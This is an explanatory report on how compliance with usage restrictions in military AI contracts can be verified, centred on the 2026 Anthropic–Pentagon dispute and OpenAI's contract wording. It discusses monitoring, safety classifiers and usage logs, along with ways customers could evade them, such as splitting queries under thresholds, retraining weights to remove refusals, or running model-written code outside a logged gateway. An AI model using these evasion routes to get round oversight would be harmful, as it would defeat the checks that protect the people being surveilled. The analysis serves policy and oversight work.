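# Verifying that usage restrictions in AI contracts are honored

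## What a usage restriction is and what it takes to verify one

A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids a customer from using an AI system for stated purposes or in stated ways. AI companies usually start from an acceptable-use policy, their standard list of forbidden uses, which a contract may adopt, change or override. Verifying a restriction means collecting evidence of the customer's compliance that is strong enough to convince someone who does not want to rely on the customer's word.

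The example from here on is a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Such a ban was central to a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The ban is hard to check because nearly every step of mass surveillance, taken alone, looks like ordinary office work, such as matching two lists or summarizing what someone did in March.

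### The parties

The vendor makes the model, an integrator builds it into another product, a cloud host runs the computers, and the customer uses the result. One company can fill several of these roles, but in military work different organizations often fill them. The CDAO (2025), DoD's office for digital technology and AI, listed several routes by which models reach the department's staff, including an Army workspace powered by Ask Sage and the Maven Smart System platform. Claude reached classified networks through Maven, a product of the software company Palantir, as the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Among cloud hosts, Oracle (2026) announced its own agreement with DoD covering classified cloud networks.

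These layers affect who can enforce which restrictions. Tillipman argues that a vendor that contracts directly with DoD has different leverage from one whose model sits inside another contractor's platform, because in the latter case a separate commercial agreement between vendor and integrator may govern how the model is used in the field. The vendor may then have no contract with the people whose conduct it wants to limit.

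A single customer can also include many users. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, DoD's own AI platform, in its first five months, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The official who signs a contract is almost never the analyst who types the prompt, and an analyst can break a restriction without having read it.

### How the question became pressing

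DoD signed its agreements with the leading AI companies in less than a year.

| Date | Companies | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 (announced) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Prototype contracts, each with a $200 million ceiling |
| February 2026 | xAI | Use in classified systems |
| February 27, 2026 | OpenAI | Use on classified networks |
| Late April 2026 (press reports) | Google | Classified work |
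| May 1, 2026 (announced) | SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Use on classified networks "for lawful operational use" |

The February date for xAI comes from a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent to the Secretary of Defense in July. OpenAI's date appears on an amended contract described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages of documents the site obtained through a lawsuit. News of Google's deal came out a few days before the May announcement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

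DoD changed its policy on contract terms between the first and second rows of the table. In a strategy memo dated January 9 (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Under that standard, the customer may do whatever the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. The memo also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

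The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. DoD then blacklisted the company. The court found the blacklisting unlawful in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld it in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was not among the eight companies that signed in May 2026.

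Nobody outside the deals can say with confidence what limits those eight accepted. Warren complained that DoD had told Congress nothing about the substance of the contracts except that they allow all lawful operational use. A specific ban differs in practice from an "any lawful use" term. Warren notes that DoD regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include personal data on American citizens. A ban on mass surveillance could forbid running a model over such data even where the law allows it. Checking either term requires facts about what the customer did with the model, but checking "any lawful use" also requires a legal opinion, and in practice the first one will come from the government.

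### Promises, blocks and monitoring

A vendor can uphold a restriction by having the customer promise to follow it, building a technical block, or monitoring what the customer does. Anthropic combines all three for the commercial version of Claude. It trains the model to follow human intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and has users agree to a usage policy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy in the DoD deployment was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and that Anthropic had no direct view of how the department used the model.

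A promise on its own defines what counts as a breach and gives the vendor grounds to end the contract if a breach comes to light some other way, but it produces no evidence of whether it is being kept.

Technical blocks have the advantage of acting at the moment of use, but they respond to the content of a request, while a usage restriction is usually about its purpose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, ran into this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix it. A block on tracing people's movements would have the same problem. It would hinder an officer looking for a missing soldier, and it might miss an analyst who had replaced every name with a number.

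Monitoring leaves a restricted use possible but keeps a record for someone to examine. The basic record is the usage log, which stores prompts, outputs, accounts, times and tool calls (when a model queries a database or runs another program). Because there can be millions of prompts, too many for people to read, vendors also run usage classifiers, software that scores prompts or outputs for signs of a forbidden use. Vendors call the filters, classifiers and monitoring around a model the safety stack.

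OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company has contract language against domestic surveillance, a safety stack that it runs itself, and staff with security clearances who stay involved. It criticizes other labs for relying mainly on usage policies. Tillipman accepts that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper, but asks what happens if it blocks something that the "any lawful use" term permits. She reads the January memo as a hint of DoD's answer, since its demand for models free from usage policy constraints can cover technical guardrails as well as contract terms. If she is right, a vendor needs the customer's consent to block and monitor uses, as it does to restrict them by contract.

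### Kept, noticed, shown

People who ask whether a restriction "works" may be asking whether it was followed, whether anyone would notice a breach, or whether the customer or the vendor could show an outsider that there had been none. The answers can differ for the same contract.

As far as anyone outside knows, DoD may have honored every restriction it has accepted. That would settle whether it kept the term but leave the other questions open. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The strike did not necessarily breach Anthropic's terms. But a vendor that cannot tell whether the military used its model in a particular operation can hardly tell whether an intelligence analyst used it on a prohibited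 dataset.

The more likely monitoring is to catch a breach, the more an absence of alarms should reassure an observer. Let *p* be the observer's estimate, before looking, of the chance that the customer has broken the term, and *d* the chance that monitoring would catch a breach if there were one. If monitoring never raises false alarms and has raised no alarm, the estimate should become *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). For illustration, suppose *p* is 20%. If monitoring catches nine breaches in ten, a year without an alarm lowers the estimate to about 2.4%. If it catches nothing, the estimate stays at 20% however many years pass without an alarm.

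Showing compliance to an outsider is harder still, and researchers who study AI treaties have thought about it more than most contract lawyers have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes methods that should work for any rule that can be stated in measurable properties of models, code and data, including the prompts and outputs of a model in use. "No mass surveillance of Americans" does not meet that condition. Someone has to decide how many people count as "mass" and whether analyzing records the customer already holds counts as surveillance. A list of phone identifiers also does not reveal nationality. A version that an auditor could test might forbid any job that combines location records for more than 100 US persons without a case number. But that rule is narrower than the original, and a customer could stay under the threshold by splitting up a job.

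The claim is also that something did not happen, and proving that requires complete records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how an operator of AI chips might do this. Each chip issues receipts for its workloads, and the operator adds up a month's receipts to show that the whole set of chips did no AI work. The total is convincing only if it covers every chip. Similarly, a customer that hands over a thousand innocent prompts has shown very little, because the surveillance could be in the prompts it withheld. The paper also mentions a more modest claim, that particular safeguards against a given use were in place, which is easier to prove but does not establish that the customer kept the term.

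Current proposals in Congress would do little to verify either claim. A Senate bill described by Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, would require large AI contractors to report security incidents and worrying model behavior to DoD, and to certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate. These reports would give the customer information about the vendor's model, but verifying a usage restriction requires the vendor to get information from the customer.

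### Diversion and misuse

Governments that supply weapons and vehicles to other countries have long dealt with a version of this problem. They distinguish diversion, where an item reaches someone who isn't allowed to have it, from misuse, where the permitted holder uses it for a forbidden purpose.

Diversion and misuse both appear in the work of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes a suspected diversion in which an American official noticed markings on US-provided vehicles that suggested the recipient had passed them to an unauthorized unit. The clearest example of misuse is in GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022). The Department of Defense (DoD) had given Guatemala Jeeps for a counter-narcotics task force. On August 31, 2018, seven of them, fitted with weapons, circled the US embassy in what DoD judged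 to be an attempt at intimidation.

An inspector who counted the Jeeps that evening would have found them all with their authorized recipients. In AI, diversion occurs when someone steals a copy of a model or a customer lends its account to another agency, and vendors can guard against this with identity checks and model security. Mass surveillance by an agency with a valid contract and properly registered accounts is misuse, and these measures would not detect it.

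### Four types of deployment

What record would reveal a breach, and who would hold it, depends mostly on where the model runs.

When the vendor hosts the service, as in most commercial use, the customer's prompts travel to computers that the vendor controls. The vendor can keep a usage log, and a breach of the surveillance ban would probably show up there as a pattern across many requests. For example, one group of accounts might ask for the movements of thousands of people, with tool calls to the same location database each time. The vendor loses most of this evidence if it has agreed to zero data retention, which means it does not store prompts and outputs after answering. Even a full log can miss evidence, because the customer can do the revealing part of the work on its own machines and send the model only the rest.

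OpenAI says its DoD deployment runs in a government cloud where OpenAI operates the safety stack. It says this lets it "independently verify" that the customer does not cross OpenAI's red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. Evidence of a violation would be a cluster of classifier alerts and the prompts that triggered them, reviewed by a cleared employee with permission to see them. Verification depends heavily on that permission. The February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section titled "System Oversight" that may cover it, but the entire section is redacted in the copy released to The Intercept. OpenAI's verification would also be independent only of DoD, so a member of Congress or a journalist would still be relying on OpenAI's account.

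Some models run on closed networks that the vendor cannot enter. The best-documented case is Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role ended with supplying the model to the Department of Defense or its main contractor. Once the model was running, Anthropic could not see prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts that might point to mass surveillance, but Anthropic, the party with the strongest interest in reading them, has no access. Detecting such surveillance would depend on the department's own overseers, an integrator or cloud host with access to the system, or an employee willing to speak up.

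A customer that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on its own hardware and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Usage logs exist only if the customer chooses to keep them. Evidence of mass surveillance would have to come from other sources, such as a purchase order for bulk location data, an insider's testimony, or documents in a lawsuit. Diversion is also a concern, because someone can copy the weights to another party while the original file stays in place.

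One vendor can have customers in several of these positions at once. The refusals the CDC encountered came from the commercial version of Claude, while DoD was using Claude Gov, so two parts of the same government were using the same company's models with quite different levels of visibility. DoD's May 2026 announcement names the classified networks that the eight companies will serve (Impact Levels 6 and 7) but does not indicate which companies, if any, will run a safety stack there.

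## Establishing what was agreed and writing terms that can be checked

An auditor checking a usage restriction has to start from the signed contract, and hardly anyone outside the Pentagon deals has seen one. OpenAI published only a few paragraphs of its agreement when it announced the deal in February 2026. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, promised a fuller explanation, then told a critic within days that she did not think she had to share contract language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the confusion only by releasing the contract.

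### Which text the parties signed

The Intercept got its 400-odd pages of contract documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. Many pages are heavily redacted. Only OpenAI's documents included a contract for classified networks, and in September 2026 the site was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network contracts.

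There was a dispute over whether one of the OpenAI documents, a contract version labeled P00003, was actually a contract. It lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among what the company must deliver and defines them as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates." A model that rarely refuses has fewer technical blocks, so an auditor would want to know whether OpenAI had promised to deliver such a model. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

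The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that when the site asked about the phrase, a Justice Department lawyer representing DoD confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the site had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer. A DoD official then suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he was unsure what it was or why DoD had released it. Days later the lawyer wrote that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

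OpenAI says DoD proposed the phrase, OpenAI rejected it, and DoD took it out. That is plausible, since agencies do sometimes release the wrong file. But the site had asked only for executed documents, none of the pages is marked as a draft, and neither side had produced the correct version when the story ran. DoD's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesman said the phrase is not in any "active" contract with the company. That would be true even if the February 6 version had contained the phrase, as long as the version signed on February 27 does not. The government completely redacted the matching section of the February 27 version.

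The surveillance terms have a similar problem. OpenAI announced extra language on March 2, but Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported the next day that the parties had not formally signed it. OpenAI also says DoD affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he does not believe the contract contains this provision. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. In September an OpenAI spokesman said that the signed agreement reflects the company's red lines, but he did not provide the wording.

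An auditor would need the signed contract, every amendment and every policy it refers to, with written confirmation from both sides that the set is complete. Without that, a customer accused of a breach can claim that the auditor is relying on a draft.

### Anthropic's bans and OpenAI's wording

Anthropic's two red lines were absolute bans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for DoD work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always included both bans. DoD had known of and accepted these limits for more than a year, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

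OpenAI's contract text, as the company published it, first lets DoD use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then adds limits, most of them tied to existing law.

| Text | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy for DoD | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI, February 28 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with" a list of laws and directives | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or DoD policy requires human control |
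| OpenAI, added March 2 | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including deliberate tracking with purchased data | No addition |

The February wording had a large gap. It covered only "private information," so it did not stop DoD from using personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Government agencies may lawfully buy such data, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026). The March addition improves the wording by naming commercially acquired data.

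OpenAI's staff gave two different answers to questions about purchased data. Mulligan said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze it at scale. The Intercept called that false, noting that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought access to Americans' location data and that the Pentagon had told Senator Ron Wyden the agency's lawyers approved. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the agreement itself does not permit such analysis, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Barak's answer is more useful to an auditor because someone could, in principle, check it against the text of the agreement.

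Three phrases decide how much the March language covers.

The first is "intentionally," since the new text bars only intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman argues that without a definition of domestic surveillance, the parties could disagree about whether the ban covers information on Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group, the government has long described its collection of Americans' communications as incidental to spying on foreigners. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map everyone who phoned a suspect in Yemen, and the answer includes 3,000 Americans. An auditor could tell from the usage log that the model produced the map, but not whether the analyst wanted the Americans in it. A word like "intentionally" is reasonable, since otherwise one stray American name in a foreign file would be a breach.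 Tillipman suggests either defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or setting rules for how staff must handle them.

The next phrase, "consistent with applicable laws," opens the same sentence. It may only confirm that the ban fits with existing law, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case the sentence adds nothing to "any lawful use." Tillipman leans toward the second reading because the rest of the published text leaves interpretation to the government. But the following sentence supports OpenAI's side. It says DoD understands the limit to cover purchased data, which agencies may lawfully buy. If the ban covered only illegal surveillance, that sentence would add little, and courts usually prefer readings that give every sentence some effect.

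OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today," so that later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published paragraphs only partly support this. They date DoD's directive on autonomous weapons January 25, 2023. But they identify the surveillance statutes by the years Congress passed them, 1947 and 1978, although Congress has amended both many times. They also mention "applicable" DoD directives without a date. OpenAI's national security lead said the company meant "lawful" as of signing. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on the deal, replies that contract law does not usually work that way and that DoD can change many of the rules itself.

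The law did change within months. *Time to Make a Deal* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that by early July 2026 the Supreme Court had closed off one method of warrantless surveillance, and a law authorizing bulk surveillance of foreigners, which also collected Americans' data, had expired. Both changes tightened the rules, so DoD had to follow them whatever the contract said. Freezing the contract's legal standards at signing would matter if Congress restored the expired power in a broader form. An auditor would then have to reconstruct the statutes, directives and internal legal opinions as they stood on the day of signing, some of which are likely to be classified.

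### Who decides what the words mean

Tillipman mainly criticizes OpenAI's wording for leaving the government to interpret its own limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that the vendor could enforce, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws and policies that DoD applies. She writes that the government is then often the only interpreter at the moment of use, and a vendor's remedies come afterwards. Both sides may agree now about what the Fourth Amendment requires, but the limit changes if the government changes its interpretation.

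OpenAI tells critics that the contract wording is one of several protections, along with its safety stack and its own cleared staff. It adds that DoD regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans to conduct it. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman (2026) concedes that OpenAI's control over the deployment may constrain DoD more in practice than the clauses Anthropic asked for. But OpenAI also needs a definition of "mass domestic surveillance" to enforce the restriction through its safety stack, and its account does not give one. Tech Policy Press asked the company what the term covers and which forms of such surveillance, if any, the law now permits.

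DoD has serious reasons for wanting to be the only one interpreting the terms. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, compared AI to military aircraft in an interview, saying that DoD decides where to fly the planes it buys from Boeing or Lockheed (CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). He also said that he asked Anthropic about a hypersonic missile that gave the military two minutes to respond, and that the company's people told him to call them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025. Michael acknowledges that Anthropic denies his version.

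Another worry is that each vendor would bring its own rules. CDR Salamander, a military blogger who served in Kabul, recalls planning operations around the limits each allied country had put on its troops. A commander using models from eight companies could face the same difficulty. The argument from democratic control also has supporters outside DoD. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that she worries about private companies making wartime decisions that are the responsibility of states.

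The government has tried to extend its position beyond the military. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs much of civilian federal purchasing, proposed an AI clause that would override a vendor's terms of service, according to *AI for Government* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The vendors reply that the law has gaps. Amodei told Michael that US law does permit some domestic surveillance, and that DoD's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines," according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). In his view, AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Anthropic knows how its models fail, and the company warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Late in the talks, an Anthropic spokesperson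 told Fortune (2026) that DoD's compromise text included legal wording that would let DoD disregard the safeguards at will.

Vendors can add that nobody forces DoD to buy from them. Amodei offered several times to help DoD move off Claude if it wanted a different supplier. The blogger Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, says that such use restrictions are entirely ordinary in defense contracts, which would weaken the comparison with aircraft.

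Michael's missile example is a good argument against requiring DoD to ask a vendor for permission during an attack. Accounts differ on how much Anthropic wanted such a requirement. Michael said in a court declaration that the company had offered exceptions to its red lines if DoD called for authorization in real time, while the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic sought any limit on operational decisions beyond the usage policy. But the example is a weak argument against keeping a record that an auditor reads a month later. A contract can leave the legal judgment with DoD and still contain terms whose breach is a question of fact.

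### Four kinds of restriction

How easily an auditor can establish a breach depends on what the term forbids.

| Kind | Example | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| By purpose | No surveillance of Americans | Evidence of what the user did and why |
| By act | No bulk queries on named persons | Usage logs |
| By system | No deployment on weapons or other edge devices | An inventory of where the model runs and what it connects to |
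| By procedure | A register of uses, with prior approval | A use with no matching entry or approval |

A purpose restriction forbids the harm itself, so it still applies when the customer finds a new method. But purpose is hard to prove because the reason for a query may exist only in someone's head or in an email the auditor never sees.

An auditor or a program can check restrictions on acts, for example by counting queries, without having to judge the customer's motive. But these restrictions can also prohibit innocent work, such as a personnel office looking up 5,000 soldiers by name, and a customer can avoid them by changing method. A ban on searching for names would miss a concern raised in Astral Codex Ten, that an AI could read every message in a large database and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score without anyone typing a name.

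Edge devices are computers in the field, such as those on board a drone. A rule against putting the model on them is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can confirm where the model is without seeing what anyone asked it. That makes system restrictions attractive on classified networks. OpenAI relies on one when it says that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because in its view such weapons would need the model on board. But a model running in a data center could still choose targets and send them to a drone by radio. Barring a particular agency has a similar limit. Account records would show whether the NSA had logged in, but not whether another office was running queries on its behalf.

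Procedural restrictions make the customer create the evidence. If the customer must record a reason for every sensitive use, an auditor can look for uses without one, and an official who lies has to do so in writing. But a customer can complete all the paperwork and still carry out the surveillance.

The FBI's searches of data collected under Section 702, the foreign-surveillance law, show how such a rule can fail. The law required agents to get an attorney's approval and record a factual basis before searching the data for information about Americans. For one search method, the FBI did neither, according to testimony published by the Brennan Center (2026). The government did not track or audit those searches, so nobody knows how many there were or how many broke the rules. A register is only useful if there is also a separate record of the searches.

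### Rewriting the surveillance clause

The four kinds work better in combination. An auditor cannot do much with "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance," but could test terms like these:

1. The model may reach location, communications, financial and web-browsing records only through a gateway that logs every query and the records returned.
2. Any project that uses the model on such records about more than 100 Americans in 30 days needs an entry in a register. A named official signs it and gives the legal authority, the data source and the reason.
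3. No project may use the model on such records about more than 10,000 Americans in 30 days.
4. A person counts as American unless the project's file gives a reason to think otherwise.
5. In an emergency, the official may make the register entry up to 72 hours after the work begins.

The numbers are illustrative, and the parties would have to negotiate the actual ones. The fifth term deals with the missile problem because under it nobody has to call the vendor or wait for approval.

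To test compliance, the auditor groups the queries in the gateway log by project, counts the different people covered in each 30-day period and compares the totals with the register. If a project covers 400 Americans in a period and has no entry, that is a breach, whatever its staff intended. Counting by project makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting up the work. Twelve jobs covering 90 people each, with no overlap, would stay under a limit of 100 per job, but together they cover 1,080 people and need an entry.

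The new wording still misses much of what the old wording forbids. An agency could follow 40 journalists for a year without making a register entry. That may not count as mass surveillance, but OpenAI's March language omits the word "mass" and would forbid such surveillance if it was deliberate. Thirty offices could each run a project on 9,000 people and cover 270,000 between them. An auditor could add up the projects, but then DoD's ordinary casework might exceed the cap. Photographs from street cameras and public social-media posts are not on the list of records. Officials could also write false reasons in the register or label Americans as foreigners, and the auditor would find out only by checking a sample of files against other evidence.

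The terms would also forbid some harmless work. If DoD used the model to locate 20,000 service members and their families before a hurricane, it would break the third term, though few people would call that surveillance.

A violation is hardest to catch when the model never processes the records itself. An analyst could ask the model to write a program that matches phone locations to home addresses, then run it on DoD computers against data on millions of people. The gateway would not log that run. A ban on writing such programs would not help much, because code that matches two tables looks the same whether the tables hold phone locations or spare parts.

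The parties should keep the original ban alongside the testable terms and state that meeting the tests does not prove compliance with the ban. An auditor can run the tests every month, and the vendor still has grounds to act under the ban if an employee or a court case reveals surveillance that the tests missed. The monthly check requires DoD to let someone else read the gateway log.

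## Finding out what the vendor can see in government systems

A vendor could read a gateway log like that only if DoD agreed, and there is little public evidence that DoD has agreed to anything similar. The best information on what vendors can see comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its blacklisting. DoD's case initially relied on the claim that Anthropic could still reach Claude after delivering it, so Anthropic had to explain to a court what access it had.

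### What Anthropic could see

In a memo of March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war. Anthropic answered with a declaration in which Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, said that the company has no access to a model after handing it to DoD or a main contractor. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and DoD test before anyone uses it. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

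Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed in her order of August 27, 2026, and held that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation. A vendor's own employee is not an ideal witness, but DoD controlled the systems he described and had reason to contradict him. Instead, it backed away from its own claim. On March 17, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. DoD's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern."

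Anthropic took the same position in a separate appeal in Washington. In an April filing there, it said it had no visibility into its models or control over them once DoD had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026).

Claude Gov's risk scores are a limited kind of monitoring. Unlike the safeguards on the commercial version, they cannot block a prompt or affect the answer, and Anthropic cannot read them. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to track thousands of Americans, a government or contractor server might now hold a series of high scores. Lin did not say who can read the scores, or whether anyone does.

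DoD's counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the company could probably have found cleared employees to review the scores, but it had no arrangement that gave them access.

The same lack of access that keeps Anthropic from verifying its restrictions also helped it in court, where it was the company's best answer to the charge that it might sabotage a military operation. A vendor with a live connection to DoD's prompts would have found that charge harder to rebut, and other companies' lawyers have presumably noticed. A contract can let a vendor read logs without giving it the power to switch off a model, but a vendor that asks to read logs should now expect DoD to treat the request as a security question.

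### OpenAI's claim that it can verify

OpenAI says it is in a much better position. It relies on a cloud-only deployment, a safety stack it runs itself, and cleared staff. It says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack and will not supply models without guardrails.

Cloud hosting does not by itself let a vendor see anything. Cloud providers were involved in deploying Claude Gov too, and Anthropic could not see any prompts. OpenAI has not explained whether its staff receive alerts from its classifiers or may read the prompts that triggered them. The contract paragraphs it published cover what DoD may do with the system, and none gives OpenAI a right to read logs.

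More is publicly known about the staff. According to The Intercept, the February 27 contract amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and allows them to go to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer at a command headquarters could well notice a project built on Americans' phone records. But the engineer is there to help the users, would see only that command's work, and could not freely describe classified work to managers in San Francisco. OpenAI also promises that safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop" and help improve its systems over time. That could mean either reviewing suspicious use or tuning the classifiers.

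In an internal memo that The Information published and Lin's order summarizes, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater." He was writing about a rival within hours of losing DoD's business, so his opinion should not carry much weight. The missing contract text is a better reason for doubt.

| Vendor | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It could not see prompts or risk scores in Claude Gov | Who can read the scores, and what they do about high ones |
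| OpenAI | It says it runs the safety stack and has cleared staff involved | The "System Oversight" section, and whether staff can open flagged prompts |
| Google and xAI | Redacted papers from their 2025 contracts and later amendments, with no oversight section | Their contracts for classified networks |

The heading of OpenAI's redacted "System Oversight" section suggests that the parties agreed on something about oversight, but it does not show who oversees whom. The section might let OpenAI monitor DoD's use, or it could equally let DoD inspect OpenAI's safety stack.

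The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies see less, because an oversight section would most likely be in their classified-network contracts, which were not among those papers. The evidence would be stronger if DoD released those contracts and they had no such section either.

All four of the 2025 contracts include a provision under which DoD may give the vendors test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. A vendor could learn from a briefing that an intelligence office uses its model on location data. But DoD chooses what the briefings cover, and an office that was breaking a restriction would be unlikely to say so.

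### What integrators add

Anthropic's position was weaker still because it supplied DoD through other companies. Claude Gov became available to the department in March 2025 through partner platforms, and it was the partners that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. When Michael complained about Anthropic's conduct, he referred to the terms of its contract "with our Prime contractor."

An integrator such as Palantir can know things about a deployment that can't be learned from the model's maker or the model's log. On an integrated platform, an analyst might draw a box on a map and press a button instead of typing a prompt. The platform then fetches the records, writes the prompt and sends it to the model. The log would contain a standard instruction and a table of numbers, but the integrator would know what the button is for because it built it.

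That makes the integrator the company best placed to notice a breach, but it has little reason to look for one, because DoD is its customer and the restriction came from a supplier. A vendor that sells through an integrator would need their agreement to require the integrator to keep usage logs and report suspected breaches. The integrator could report breaches only if its own contract with DoD allowed it to disclose what it saw.

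### How vendors hear about military operations

A vendor without access to logs can ask its business partners, and Anthropic seems to have tried this once. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation in a comment to a company that supplies DoD with operational software. The court papers do not establish whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics, or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei later told DoD that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

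Lin named neither the operation nor the software company. Her account resembles press reports from February 2026 that an Anthropic employee had asked Palantir about Claude's role in the January raid in Venezuela. Even if both describe the same episode, the public evidence does not establish how Anthropic first heard that the military might have used Claude in the raid.

DoD held the question against Anthropic, and Michael's memo listed it among the developments that had made the company an unacceptable risk. Lin rejected that reasoning and wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking "probing questions." But Anthropic had to sue to get that ruling, and other vendors may decide it is safer not to ask.

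Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command used Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran, including for "target identification." That does not establish that Claude helped select the school. To find out, someone would have to trace the target through the military's own records, and Anthropic had no access to them.

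Both episodes concern combat, where DoD's case for secrecy is strongest. But a raid or an airstrike makes the news, so the vendor at least knows there is something to ask about. With domestic surveillance, an agency could track Americans' phones for years without any public event that would prompt the vendor to ask.

### The GSA clause

A standard contract clause for civilian agencies now settles much of this in advance. The General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft in March 2026 and a heavily revised one in June. It announced the final version on September 28, and the clause took effect on October 19, according to the law firm Covington. GSA issued it as a "class deviation," which lets contracting officers use it before GSA completes formal rulemaking.

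The clause applies to contracts made through GSA, so it does not govern the DoD agreements described above. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, Tillipman (2026) expects other agencies to treat it as a template. The clause also matters to Anthropic, which still sells to civilian agencies. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA expanded its agreement with the company in late October and offered agencies 40% off Claude usage.

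A vendor would first check whether its own restrictions survive. The final clause takes precedence over any conflicting vendor policy, terms of service or click-through agreement, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). How far it overrides a vendor's restrictions depends on what else the clause grants the government. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a license to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and said the system must not refuse requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. A vendor's ban on lawful surveillance would have conflicted with that draft.

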